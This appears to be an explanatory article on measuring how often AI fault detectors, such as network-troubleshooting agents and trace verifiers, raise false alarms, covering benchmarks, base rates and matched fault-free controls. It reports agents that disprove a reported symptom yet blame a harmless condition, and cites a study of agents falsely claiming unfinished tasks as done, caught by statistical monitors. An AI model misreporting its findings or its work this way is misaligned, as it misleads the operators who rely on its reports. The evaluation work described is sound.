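# Measuring how often AI fault detectors raise false alarms when nothing is wrong

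## What a false-positive rate measures, and why a test needs cases with no fault

A fault detector examines something, such as a network, a program, a machine or another system's work, and reports whether it contains a fault. AI systems now do much of this checking. Some are language-model agents that run diagnostic commands, some are models prompted to act as judges, and some are statistical monitors that track a stream of measurements. Any of them can miss a real fault or report one that does not exist. The false-positive rate, also called the false-alarm rate, measures how often a detector reports a fault when there is none.

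In one helpdesk ticket, users of four office machines complain that their default gateway, the router address through which they reach everything else, drops out for a few seconds at random. They suspect a failing interface on one router and want the fault confirmed. A language-model agent gets the ticket, an outline of the network and tools for testing connections and reading routing tables. But the network is working. The machines reach the gateway with no packet loss, and the suspect interface is stable. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) wrote this ticket for *FaulT-Bench* to see what agents do with a false report, and the only correct answer is that nothing is wrong. The agents that got such tickets wrong had usually disproved the reported symptom but then kept probing until they found a harmless condition to report as the cause, a failure known as over-diagnosis.

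### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every answer from a detector falls into one of four cells.

| | The case contains a fault | The case contains no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports a fault** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Detector reports no fault** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual rates are fractions of these counts:

- Detection rate (sensitivity, recall) = TP / (TP + FN)
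- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- True-negative rate (specificity) = TN / (FP + TN), which is one minus the false-positive rate
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases

The detection rate uses only the faulty cases and the false-positive rate only the clean ones. Precision and accuracy use both, so they change when the proportion of faulty cases changes, even if the detector stays the same.

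Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had language models review 13 engineering requirements against nine quality categories, which makes 117 yes-or-no judgments per review. Human experts had found a problem in about 26% of those cases. Over 100 reviews, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a median accuracy of 74%, the same score a program that never flags anything would get. The separate rates are more informative. The model found a median of 33% of the real problems and flagged 11% of the cases with no problem.

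A high detection rate can be just as uninformative. A detector that ignores its input and flags a random 95% of cases will catch about 95% of the faults, but it will also flag about 95% of the clean cases. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that check bibliographies for fabricated references. Several small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of the entries, and the paper describes the resulting detection rate as "carrying no information". A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate of the same detector under the same settings.

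### When every case has a fault

Many benchmarks leave out the clean cases altogether. FP and TN are then both zero, and the false-positive rate is zero divided by zero.

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduced NIKA, a benchmark with a detection task in which an agent must decide whether the state of a network is normal or anomalous. The paper points out that operators need this decision to sort real alerts from false ones. Yet each of the 640 incidents contains a fault. On a subset of 150, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% for "detection accuracy", the smaller GPT-5-mini 74% and the open-weight GPT-OSS:20B 19%. These are detection rates, so a one-line script that always answers "anomalous" would score 100%. GPT-OSS:20B might raise the fewest false alarms of the three models on a healthy network, but the benchmark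 has no fault-free cases to test this.

NIKA also asks for the faulty device and the root cause. The one-line script would fail these tasks, and GPT-5's scores drop to 69% for the device and 55% for the root cause. But an agent can be very good at locating faults that exist and still be unable to stop when there is nothing to locate. Tseng and colleagues similarly point out that while a fault exists, an agent that checks the ticket and one that simply believes it can reach the same diagnosis. Telling them apart requires a healthy network. Tuning an agent only on faulty cases also rewards every change that makes it readier to report a fault, with no penalty for false alarms.

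So a test needs no-fault runs, meaning runs on cases known to contain no fault (a set of them is the null condition). Confirming that a case has no fault takes some work. Tseng and colleagues checked the relevant behaviour of each healthy network beforehand and documented deliberate restrictions, such as blocked traffic between offices, so that nobody would mistake them for faults. Kim and colleagues audited their labels and reclassified 27 references in one set from fabricated to real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27, and the old labels would have counted those false alarms as correct detections.

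### Precision is a different question

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. This probability is called precision, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain a fault.

In a set of 1,000 cases with a base rate of 2%, 20 are faulty and 980 are clean. A detector with a 95% detection rate catches 19 of the 20 faulty cases. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 98 of the 980 clean cases. Of the 117 alarms, 19 are real, so the detector's precision is about 16%. The table shows the same calculation with one number changed at a time.

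| Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 475 | 50 | 90% |

Making the detection rate perfect adds only one real alarm and hardly changes the precision, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% quadruples the precision. The last row misleads people because a detector whose alarms would be mostly false in use will show 90% precision on a benchmark where half the cases are faulty. Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy, a term for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Bar-Hillel from 1980.

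The relation is simplest in odds. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1 − b)] × [d / f]

At a given base rate, precision depends on the detector only through the ratio d / f. That ratio is 9.5 in the first row of the table and, by coincidence, also for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Kim and colleagues, where the model caught 47.6% of fabricated references and flagged 5.0% of genuine ones. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference, its precision is therefore also about 16%, the highest of the independent checkers they tested. But it missed more than half of the fabrications, so precision is not enough on its own either. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but flagged 70% of the genuine references. At the same base rate, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right, not much better than the 2% expected from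 picking entries at random.

Precision on a test set therefore depends on how many faulty cases its makers chose to include, so it can't be taken as the detector's precision in use. *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, gives the example of a blood test tried on 510 presumably healthy people and 70 diabetics. The test was positive for 49 of the first group and 56 of the second. Dividing 56 by the 105 positives gives a precision of 53%, but that figure depends on how many people were recruited for each group. If 2% of the people tested had diabetes, the same test would have a precision of about 15%.

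The false-positive rate does not have this problem, which is why medical texts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* adds the condition that the settings and populations be similar. This condition matters a lot for language models. The share of clean cases in a test may not affect the rate, but the kind of clean cases and the wording of the prompt do. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% when the genuine references were recent papers, many of them too new for the model to know. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

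### Per what, and out of how many

A false-positive rate also needs a unit. The 11% that Shefa and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.7 is a rate per cell, where a cell is one requirement judged on one category. About 87 of the 117 cells had no fault, so a typical review contained nine or ten false flags. Even the best reviews had a rate of 8%, or about seven false flags, so the share of reviews with a false alarm was 100%.

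The same thing happens with detectors that check repeatedly. If each check of a healthy system has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The detector in *Prevalence Determines Precision* had a false-positive rate of 0.068 on 415 clean windows of data. At that rate, ten independent windows in a row would have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Real windows are seldom independent, and the chance is lower if false alarms tend to cluster. A monitor that checks a server once a minute, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand per check, will average between one and two false alarms a day. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining the risk over a whole sequence of steps, so an alarm at any step of a safe sequence makes that sequence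 a false alarm.

False-alarm rates are hard to compare when they are counted in different units. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of an agent on mostly healthy signals from industrial equipment, and calls the resulting 5% significantly better than existing systems. It also acknowledges that longer runs on healthy data would have produced more false alarms, and that it is unclear how existing systems would perform if their alarms were counted per healthy machine examined. This leaves the comparison largely unsupported. One event in 20 also gives a wide confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the count).

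Evaluators have to decide whether the denominator of the false-positive rate includes runs that end without an answer because the detector abstains, crashes or runs out of time. Tseng and colleagues leave these runs out and report them separately. On their vaguest tickets, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported a fault in 74% of the runs that it answered, but it gave no answer in 49% of runs. Out of all runs, about 38% ended in a false alarm and only about 13% in the correct statement that nothing was wrong. Subtracting the 38% from 100% would give a misleading true-negative rate of 62%, because the subtraction works only when every run gives an answer.

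Abstentions can distort the detection rate too. Kim and colleagues also tested their own rule-based checker, which abstains on 14% of entries. It detects 82% of fabrications with a false-positive rate of 5.1% if each abstention counts as "this reference is fine", and 99% with a false-positive rate of 5.6% if abstentions are excluded. Either convention is acceptable, but readers need to know which one was used and how many runs went unanswered.

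### Two budgets

A probe is one check that a detector makes during an investigation, such as a command, a database query or a repeated measurement. The probe budget is the maximum number of probes, turns or tokens the detector may use before it must answer. The agents in *FaulT-Bench* had 20 turns per ticket, and the tool-using models in *HALLMARK* had up to five lookups per reference. The budget can change the false-positive rate, because another probe may provide evidence that a healthy system has no fault, or may reveal an oddity that the detector mistakes for one.

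The inspection budget is the number of alarms that people, or a second system, can check in a given time. It doesn't change the evidence available to the detector, but it often determines where the operators set the alarm threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. It measures how many of these false claims a statistical detector finds when people can review only a fixed share of all runs. With 10% of runs flagged, the detector finds 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags are false alarms. In 1,000 runs, that means 50 false alarms among roughly 930 runs with no false claim, a false-positive rate of only about 5%. When people can review only 5% of runs, the same detector finds 51% of the false claims.

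## Experiments on systems known to be healthy

Few benchmarks for AI agents include healthy systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve other benchmarks that test agents on operations work, such as diagnosing outages and repairing servers. It found that only ORCA-bench fully grades healthy controls, which make up 195 of its 1,079 tasks. AIOpsLab has two such problems. *DevOps-Gym* (2026) also includes healthy systems among its monitoring tasks, although the comparison lists it as having none.

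Two studies from 2026 describe false alarms in enough detail to show how they arose. FaulT-Bench tested three agents on 72 healthy scenarios. In a much smaller study, the software company Causely asked four agents three questions each about one healthy application.

### FaulT-Bench

The eight emulated networks in FaulT-Bench have between 4 and 32 devices. Five are copies of lab networks that practitioners had published, and three come from NIKA. Each device runs real networking software in its own container, so an agent has to probe a working network to learn its state. Tseng and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios for each network, 200 in all:

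- 80 contain a fault that the ticket describes accurately.
- 48 contain a fault, but the ticket blames the wrong device or gives the wrong cause.
- 72 contain no fault, and the ticket reports one anyway.

Claude Code and SADE both ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but SADE adds a library of troubleshooting procedures and helper scripts. ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. All three agents had the same 22 tools, for tasks like testing connections, reading routing tables and running shell commands. They also had the same limit of 20 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and can include several tool calls. Each agent ran every scenario three times, giving 216 runs per agent on healthy networks.

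| Agent | Runs on healthy networks | Unanswered | Answered | Reported a fault | Share of answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 216 | 6 | 210 | 51 | 24% |
| ReAct | 216 | 7 | 209 | 33 | 16% |
| Claude Code | 216 | 18 | 198 | 21 | 11% |

In total, the agents raised false alarms in 105 of 617 answered runs (17%). These runs repeat the same 72 scenarios, so they give less information about how the agents differ than 216 separate scenarios would.

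The same agents were good at diagnosing real faults. With accurate tickets, they averaged 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the correctness of the diagnosis and the quality of the explanation. The average stayed above 0.9 when the ticket blamed the wrong device or cause. A real fault leaves evidence, such as a stopped program or a missing route, that leads the agent away from a wrong ticket. A healthy network has no evidence of this kind, so the agent has to decide when it has looked enough.

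The agents had usually disproved the reported symptom before they blamed a harmless condition, so they had the evidence they needed. Working systems contain many such conditions. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) measured how often existing data processing flags signals when nothing is wrong. In a dataset called Bank, the processing flagged two components for high latency in 97–98% of the time windows with no fault, yet these components were the root cause in only 7–14% of the windows with an incident. An agent that keeps searching a system like this will almost always find a slow component to report.

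SADE raised more than twice as many false alarms as Claude Code did with the same model and tools, so its added procedures are the likely reason. *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes these procedures. SADE first tests the connections between all hosts. If these look healthy, it starts a deeper scan of every layer of the network, because some faults leave connectivity intact. For example, a filter on one router can block routing messages while spare paths keep every host reachable. One of the scan's scripts flags devices with firewall rules that drop traffic, which can include rules that somebody added on purpose. Once the evidence matches a known fault pattern, the agent stops and submits its diagnosis. The agents in FaulT-Bench had no comparable criterion for concluding that no fault exists.

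The deeper scan helps when a fault exists. On 523 NIKA incidents, all labelled as faulty, SADE reported an anomaly in 85% of cases and Claude Code in 67%. Some of this gap may come from unanswered runs, which made up 4% of SADE's total and 15% of Claude Code's. The NIKA incidents also came without tickets, so these figures can't be combined directly with those from FaulT-Bench. Still, they suggest that SADE's procedures make it more likely to report a fault whether or not one exists.

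Checking an agent's evidence may not expose these false alarms. A language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how well each diagnosis in FaulT-Bench followed from the agent's observations. On the healthy networks, SADE had the highest average score (0.93, against 0.89 for Claude Code and 0.85 for ReAct) and the most false alarms. In a false diagnosis, the condition the agent reports is present but harmless, and the agent mistakes it for a fault.

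### The same networks with different tickets

Tseng and colleagues then rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways and left the networks unchanged. Each agent ran every rewritten ticket twice, which gave 144 runs per agent for each wording. The table gives the share of answered runs that ended in a false alarm. Identifiers are details an agent can look up, such as addresses and device names.

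| Wording of the false ticket | Identifiers per ticket | SADE | ReAct | Claude Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause (the original) | 3.2 | 24% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 2.1 | 20% | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| Non-technical, no cause, demanding | 1.9 | 27% | 37% | 19% | 28% |
| Non-technical, no cause, apologetic | 1.9 | 32% | 39% | 20% | 31% |
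| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 2.1 | 28% | 32% | 51% | 35% |
| Unsure of the cause, identifiers removed | 0 | 34% | 45% | 74% | 47% |

The pooled false-positive rate ranges from 16% to 47% on identical networks, depending on the prompt. For Claude Code, the range is 7% to 74%. Among answered runs, it had the lowest rate of the three agents on the original tickets and by far the highest on the vaguest ones, so which agent has the lowest rate depends on the ticket. Because the rate depends on both the detector and the prompt, a published figure should include the prompt used.

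Vague false reports caused more false alarms than confident ones, contrary to what research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would suggest. Replacing the apologetic tone with a demanding one lowered the pooled false-alarm rate slightly, from 31% to 28%. Making the reporter unsure of the suspected cause raised the rate from 16% to 35%, and removing the identifiers raised it further, to 47%. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to test and refute a specific claim, such as that a particular router port is failing, when a vague ticket gives it nothing definite to refute.

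The effect of certainty alone is harder to isolate. In the example Tseng and colleagues print, the certain reporter asks for someone to fix or restart the gateway device, while the unsure reporter asks for someone to look at it. A request to look may lead to a wider search, so some of the rise from 16% to 35% could come from the changed request.

SADE's false-alarm rate ranges from 20% to 34% across the wordings, so Tseng and colleagues seem too generous in describing it as a constant error that is unaffected by wording and could in principle be calibrated away. An operator who knows the average rate also still can't tell which alarms to discard.

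Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves because real helpdesk reports are hard to obtain, a limitation they acknowledge. Nobody therefore knows which row of the table is closest to a working helpdesk. Every healthy network also came with a ticket that reported a fault, so the results show how agents handle false reports. The false alarm rate could be quite different for a routine check that starts from a neutral question.

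### Runs that end without an answer

The rates above exclude runs in which an agent ran out of turns before submitting a diagnosis. Counting these runs changes the comparison between the agents on the vaguest tickets. The figures below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published percentages.

| Agent, on tickets without identifiers | False alarm | No answer | Correctly reported no fault | False alarms among answered runs |
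|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 31% | 8% | 61% | 34% |
| ReAct | 41% | 8% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude Code | 38% | 49% | 13% | 74% |

Claude Code has the highest false alarm rate among answered runs, but ReAct raised slightly more false alarms per ticket. Operators need the rate over all runs to estimate how many engineers will go out to repair healthy routers, and the rate among answered runs to judge whether to believe a diagnosis they have received.

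Some benchmarks penalise non-answers. Under the scoring rules in netx-lab's *Benchmark Methodology*, an agent earns full credit on a healthy case only if it reports a healthy network, and an inconclusive verdict gets zero, the same as a false alarm. If unanswered runs in FaulT-Bench were scored the same way, Claude Code would fail 87% of the runs on the vaguest tickets. On the original tickets, it would fail 39 of 216 runs (18%) and ReAct would fail 40 (19%), so Claude Code's lead over ReAct would almost disappear.

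Leaving out unanswered runs also makes the false-positive rate depend on the turn limit. Suppose Claude Code had no turn limit on the vaguest tickets, and the runs it already answered came out the same. Its false-positive rate could then be anywhere from 38%, if all the unfinished runs ended correctly, to 87%, if they all ended in false alarms. The published rate is 74%, and the experiment can't narrow this range.

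Unanswered runs are expensive too. They made up 9% of the 3,960 runs in the whole study but 23% of the $1,525 that the runs cost.

### The Causely study

Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, ran a comparable test on software. They work for Causely, whose product they tested. The product maintains a model of an application's services and the likely causes of their failures. An agent can query this model instead of relying only on raw logs and measurements. The test application was a demonstration web shop with 24 services. In one scenario its payment service rejected every transaction, and in the other the shop ran without that defect.

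The four agent configurations were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and two versions of HolmesGPT, an agent for operations work, with different models. Each configuration answered six questions about the faulty shop and three about the healthy one, both with and without access to the product. Only 24 of the 72 runs were therefore no-fault runs. The study reports the false-positive rates as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

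| Configuration | False alarms without Causely | False alarms with Causely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Codex | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| HolmesGPT with Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Codex's improvement from 67% to 33% is a difference of one run out of three, and so few runs are compatible with a very wide range of true rates. The study reports no confidence intervals or significance tests.

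One of the three questions about the healthy shop was neutral and asked whether there were any active incidents or issues. The other two mentioned an alert about checkout errors and asked which services it affected or what had caused it. These two resemble the false tickets in FaulT-Bench, but three questions are too few to isolate the effect of the wording.

The value of the study lies more in the three false alarms that Dalal and colleagues traced:

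- Codex found refused connections in the checkout logs and linked them to another service's restart 74 minutes earlier. It presented these leftovers as the cause of a current incident.
- HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet tried to test a connection, but the test failed because a command-line tool was unavailable in its working directory. It concluded that the checkout service was not responding and went on to describe damage to several other services.
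- HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet also blamed the checkout alert on certificate errors that were real but had nothing to do with checkout.

The old restart and the certificate errors follow the pattern from FaulT-Bench, in which an agent observes something real and wrongly treats it as the cause. The failed connection test involves a different kind of mistake, because the failure came from the agent's own tools and gave no information about the shop. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by checking whether a failed probe preceded the alarm.

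All four configurations without Causely used more time and tokens per question on the healthy shop than on the faulty one, by factors of 1.4 to 7.2. Claude Code had the largest increase, averaging 348 seconds and 909,000 tokens per question on the healthy shop, against 92 seconds and 126,000 tokens on the faulty one. The two sets had only three questions in common, and comparing only those would be fairer. But FaulT-Bench found a similar pattern, with Claude Code making about 30 tool calls per answered run on the vaguest false tickets and 13 on accurately reported faults.

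Dalal and colleagues argue that raw data gives an agent no reason to stop, so it searches until some pattern looks like an incident. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code searched the healthy shop the longest relative to its work on the faulty one and raised no false alarms. An experiment that varies the number of probes could test whether extra probes cause false alarms or just accompany difficult cases.

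With the product, an agent could get an explicit answer that there was no active root cause, which gives it a reason to stop and plausibly reduces false alarms. But the agent is then partly passing on another detector's result, so its false-positive rate depends on the product's own rate, which can't be established from one healthy shop. The study's abstract also presents a rise in root-cause accuracy from 75% to 100% as a finding about the faulty shop, but the table with those figures pools both scenarios. At least one of the three errors that disappeared was a false alarm on the healthy shop.

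Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may raise more or fewer false alarms. FaulT-Bench used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The Causely study used an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although it labels the last configuration "Gemini Pro 3". Fu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but all 20 of their tasks contain a fault.

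### Checking that a no-fault case has no fault

An alarm is false only if the system has no fault, and not injecting a fault doesn't guarantee that. The healthy shop in the Causely study had certificate errors. An agent that mentioned them when asked about "any active incidents or issues" would have been accurate, but the only answer scored as correct was that there were no active incidents. Evaluators need to decide beforehand which conditions count as faults.

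Experimenters can then measure whether the system meets that definition. Fu and colleagues run each healthy application under load before any trial and record its response times, error rates and other measurements. They use this record to judge repairs, but it would work equally well for certifying that a test case has no fault. Experimenters also need to document intended restrictions, as in FaulT-Bench.

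Tseng and colleagues verified the behaviour relevant to the false tickets, but the agents could also probe the rest of the network, where a fault could have gone unnoticed. Each network hosts nine of the 72 healthy scenarios, so one such fault could affect 27 runs per agent, more than Claude Code's 21 false alarms. There is no sign that this happened, and others can check the released logs of every run.

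A system labeled faulty can also turn out to be healthy. In the SADE paper, Tseng and colleagues found that NIKA's software sometimes failed to install the intended fault. Of 39 development runs, 17 got the lowest score from the judge. After they made sure that each fault was present, all 39 got the highest score. They argue that correcting any remaining installation failures in the test set could only improve the reported results. That holds where the agent correctly found nothing wrong, but where it reported a fault, it may have received credit for a false alarm.

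A short calculation shows how much mislabelled cases matter. Suppose that a share m of the supposedly healthy cases contain a real fault, and that the detector has a true false-positive rate f and a detection rate d. The evaluator will observe:

observed rate = (1 − m) × f + m × d

Suppose a detector has a true false alarm rate (f) of 5% and catches 90% of faults (d), and 5% of the systems assumed to be healthy are actually faulty (m). The observed false alarm rate is then 9.25%, almost double the true one, and nearly half of the apparent false alarms are correct detections. The bias is m × (d − f), so it is largest for detectors that catch most faults and raise few false alarms.

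A judge that misreads answers causes a different bias. Suppose that it records a correct "nothing is wrong" as a false alarm with probability u, and overlooks a real false alarm with probability v. Then:

observed rate = f × (1 − v) + (1 − f) × u

The table compares the two problems, with the same m and d as before, u = 3% and v = 10%.

| True false-positive rate | Observed with 5% of cases mislabelled | Observed with an erring judge |
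|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

Neither problem would change the conclusion that a detector with a 40% false-positive rate raises far too many false alarms. But a detector with a true rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 4% or 5%. Low false-positive rates are therefore the hardest to verify and need the cleanest labels.

FaulT-Bench relies less on the judge because agents submit a yes-or-no field for whether an anomaly exists. A program can count false alarms from that field, though the quality scores still rely on GPT-5-mini. Relying on a judge is a larger risk for evaluators who have only free text. Fu and colleagues had four language models judge the same 2,272 runs for signs of cheating, and the share that each model flagged ranged from 15% to 68%. Judging cheating is harder than reading whether an answer reports a fault, so these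 figures don't apply directly to false alarms, but they show that the choice of judge can matter more than the differences between the systems under test.

If people re-check a sample of the judge's decisions, they can estimate u and v and correct the observed rate:

f = (observed rate − u) / (1 − u − v)

For the 5% detector in the table, this gives (7.35% − 3%) / 0.87 = 5%. The sample has to include enough correct "nothing is wrong" answers to estimate u well, because when false alarms are rare, an error of one percentage point in u shifts the corrected rate by about one percentage point.

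## Matched pairs of faulty and fault-free cases

Testing a detector only on healthy systems measures how often it raises false alarms, but not whether it can tell a faulty case from a clean one. Testing it on unrelated faulty and clean cases can also mislead. If the faulty cases happen to be longer, a detector that reports a fault in every long case will seem to work. To avoid this, experimenters use matched pairs, which are two versions of the same case, one with a fault and one without. They give the detector each version separately, without its label.

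Both versions of a case share a task and a topic, and usually have about the same length and difficulty. If the detector gives different answers for the two, the cause must be the fault, something else that changed when the fault was injected, or chance. Pairing doesn't ensure that the clean versions resemble the cases a detector is given in ordinary use.

Experimenters can make a pair in two ways. They can edit a recording of a finished run, which keeps everything else identical but can produce a record that no real failure would leave. Or they can run the system again with the fault active, which makes the consequences realistic, but two runs of an AI agent often differ even without an injected fault.

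### PA_Fault

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, used edited recordings to test verifiers, which are detectors that check whether an agent did its work properly. The recordings show Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 acting as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Their test set, PA_Fault, has 13 families of faults with 49 pairs each, or 637 pairs. For each version, a verifier decides whether the run meets one criterion, such as "the specified call completed without error". Three of the families show how the edits work:

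- The experimenters delete a successful tool call and its result. The control keeps both.
- They add a claim to the agent's final reply about an action it never took. The control also gets an added claim, but a recorded tool call supports it.
- They add the same sentence to both replies, denying that the agent sent anything to outsiders. Only the faulty version also gets a tool call that sends something.

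Adding text to both the faulty and fault-free versions is better than deleting a call from only the faulty one, because a verifier can't succeed just by detecting added text. After a deletion, later steps may still use the missing call's result, which wouldn't happen if the call had really been omitted.

All the verifiers below ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and the results it received.

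| Verifier | Reads the trace | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | 97% | 2% | 95 |
| Autorubric, given the trace | Yes | 84% | 13% | 71 |
| Gandalf, given the trace | Yes | 74% | 7% | 67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| Gandalf | No | 52% | 43% | 9 |
| Archipelago | No | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| Autorubric | No | 51% | 68% | −17 |

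Sauron's 2% false-alarm rate is about 13 false alarms on 637 controls. Sauron accepts a claim about a run only after checking it against the source the claim cites. Sanayei and colleagues built both Sauron and the test, which is a reason for some caution, although they fixed Sauron's prompts and settings before running the test.

Access to the trace cut Gandalf's false-positive rate from 43% to 7% and Autorubric's from 68% to 13%. Both verifiers also caught more faults. Many of the criteria concern actions that appear only in the trace, so a verifier without it often lacks the evidence to judge them.

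Results vary widely between families, which the averages don't show. In one family, the experimenters change a stored value so that it no longer matches what the agent reported. Autorubric with the trace scores −94 points there, so it must have flagged at least 94% of the clean versions. It scores −20 on another family that also involves stored values. Together these two families account for roughly two thirds of its false alarms, and its false-alarm rate on the other eleven is at most about 6%.

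Autorubric's score of −94 is also odd. Autorubric can't inspect stored values, so it shouldn't be able to tell the two versions apart, and its score should be near zero. Sanayei and colleagues attribute the low scores to these verifiers missing conflicts between the agent's actions and the stored state, but a verifier that missed every conflict would also score near zero. Autorubric probably responded to some other difference between the versions, perhaps in the wording of the criterion.

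In another family, the experimenters replace a successful result with a service error and ask whether the agent attempted the action. Unlike in the other families, the correct answer is yes in both versions, so "detection" here means not blaming the agent. A verifier that always answered "met" would score 100 points on this family and zero on each of the others, for an average of 8 points, the same as Archipelago's.

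### What the difference between the two rates leaves out

Statisticians call the detection rate minus the false-positive rate Youden's J. On ordinary pairs, where the two versions have opposite correct answers, a detector that ignores its input scores about zero, however often it reports a fault. The score also stays the same when the share of faulty cases changes. But very different detectors can have the same score, as in this example with 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%:

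| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Difference in points | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35% | 60 | 19 | 343 | 5% |
| 62% | 2% | 60 | about 12 | about 20 | 39% |

The first detector finds about seven more faults than the second and raises about 323 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra fault. Treating the two detectors as equally good makes sense only if missing a fault is 49 times as bad as raising a false alarm. For a base rate b, this ratio is (1 − b) / b, which equals one only when half of all cases are faulty, as they are in a set of matched pairs.

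The ranking in PA_Fault depends on the score used. With the trace, Autorubric scores 71 points and Gandalf 67. But if 2% of cases had faults, Gandalf's alarms would be right about 18% of the time and Autorubric's about 12%.

A hospital system shows the same effect on real patients. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year. The threshold for "high risk" was set by maximising Youden's J. Of 4,982 patients in the held-out data, the model classed 1,619 as high-risk. Of these, 11.7% developed diabetes and the other 1,430 or so did not. Shueh and colleagues accept the extra false positives because the system is for screening, where missing a patient is the bigger concern. That is a reasonable choice, but Youden's J doesn't show whether the trade-off is acceptable.

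Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate. It equals (1 + J) / 2, with J as a fraction, so it has the same limitation as J.

### Clean cases that look suspicious

A test is harder when some of its clean cases resemble faulty ones. In *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a test for DREAMS, an agent that maintains a database of porous crystals and screens them for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. Software validators check each crystal file for errors. When a validator rejects unusually many files, the agent has to work out whether the validator is broken or the files really are unusual.

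The test has 24 batches of 200 files. In three faulty batches, the experimenters gave 20 bad files the scores of good ones, so that the bad files passed. In six others, they made a validator reject 6 or 12 valid files. The other 15 batches are unmodified controls. Some are random, and others have statistics like those of the faulty batches, for instance because they contain structures that really do lack hydrogen atoms.

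The agents also received a normal range for each count, such as the number of files a validator rejected. Each range covers 98% of random batches, so about 2% of clean batches fall outside any one range. With ten independent counts, about 18% of clean batches would have at least one count out of range. Every faulty batch also had at least one, so an unusual count is a reason to investigate but not enough to conclude that a validator is broken.

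Holding back any file from a clean batch or rerunning a validation step on it counted as an error. Each agent processed every batch five times, which gives 75 no-fault runs. Chen and colleagues compared DREAMS with a simpler agent with the same tools but no review after each step or at the end, a language model without tools, and a fixed rule that reran any validator whose counts fell outside a set range.

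They scored each of these by balanced accuracy, which only sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If an agent scored 0.90, for example, its detection rate and true-negative rate would add up to 1.80. Neither can exceed 1, so the true-negative rate would be at least 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at most 0.20. The agent could also get that score by raising no false alarms and detecting 80% of the faults. A higher score can therefore come from fewer false alarms, more detected faults, or both.

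When an agent reran a validator, the experimenters supplied the stored correct result, so the second check was always right. This makes the test easier than real work, where a validator with a persistent bug would repeat its mistake.

### Clean cases and ordinary use

Sanayei and colleagues also tested their verifiers on 100 ordinary personal-assistant runs, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. About 70% of the criteria were met. Counting each "unmet" verdict on these as a false alarm allows a rough comparison with the PA_Fault controls:

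| Verifier, default settings | False alarms on ordinary criteria | False alarms on PA_Fault controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 2% | 2% |
| Archipelago | 4% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 4% | 43% |
| Autorubric | 31% | 68% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 60% | 42% |

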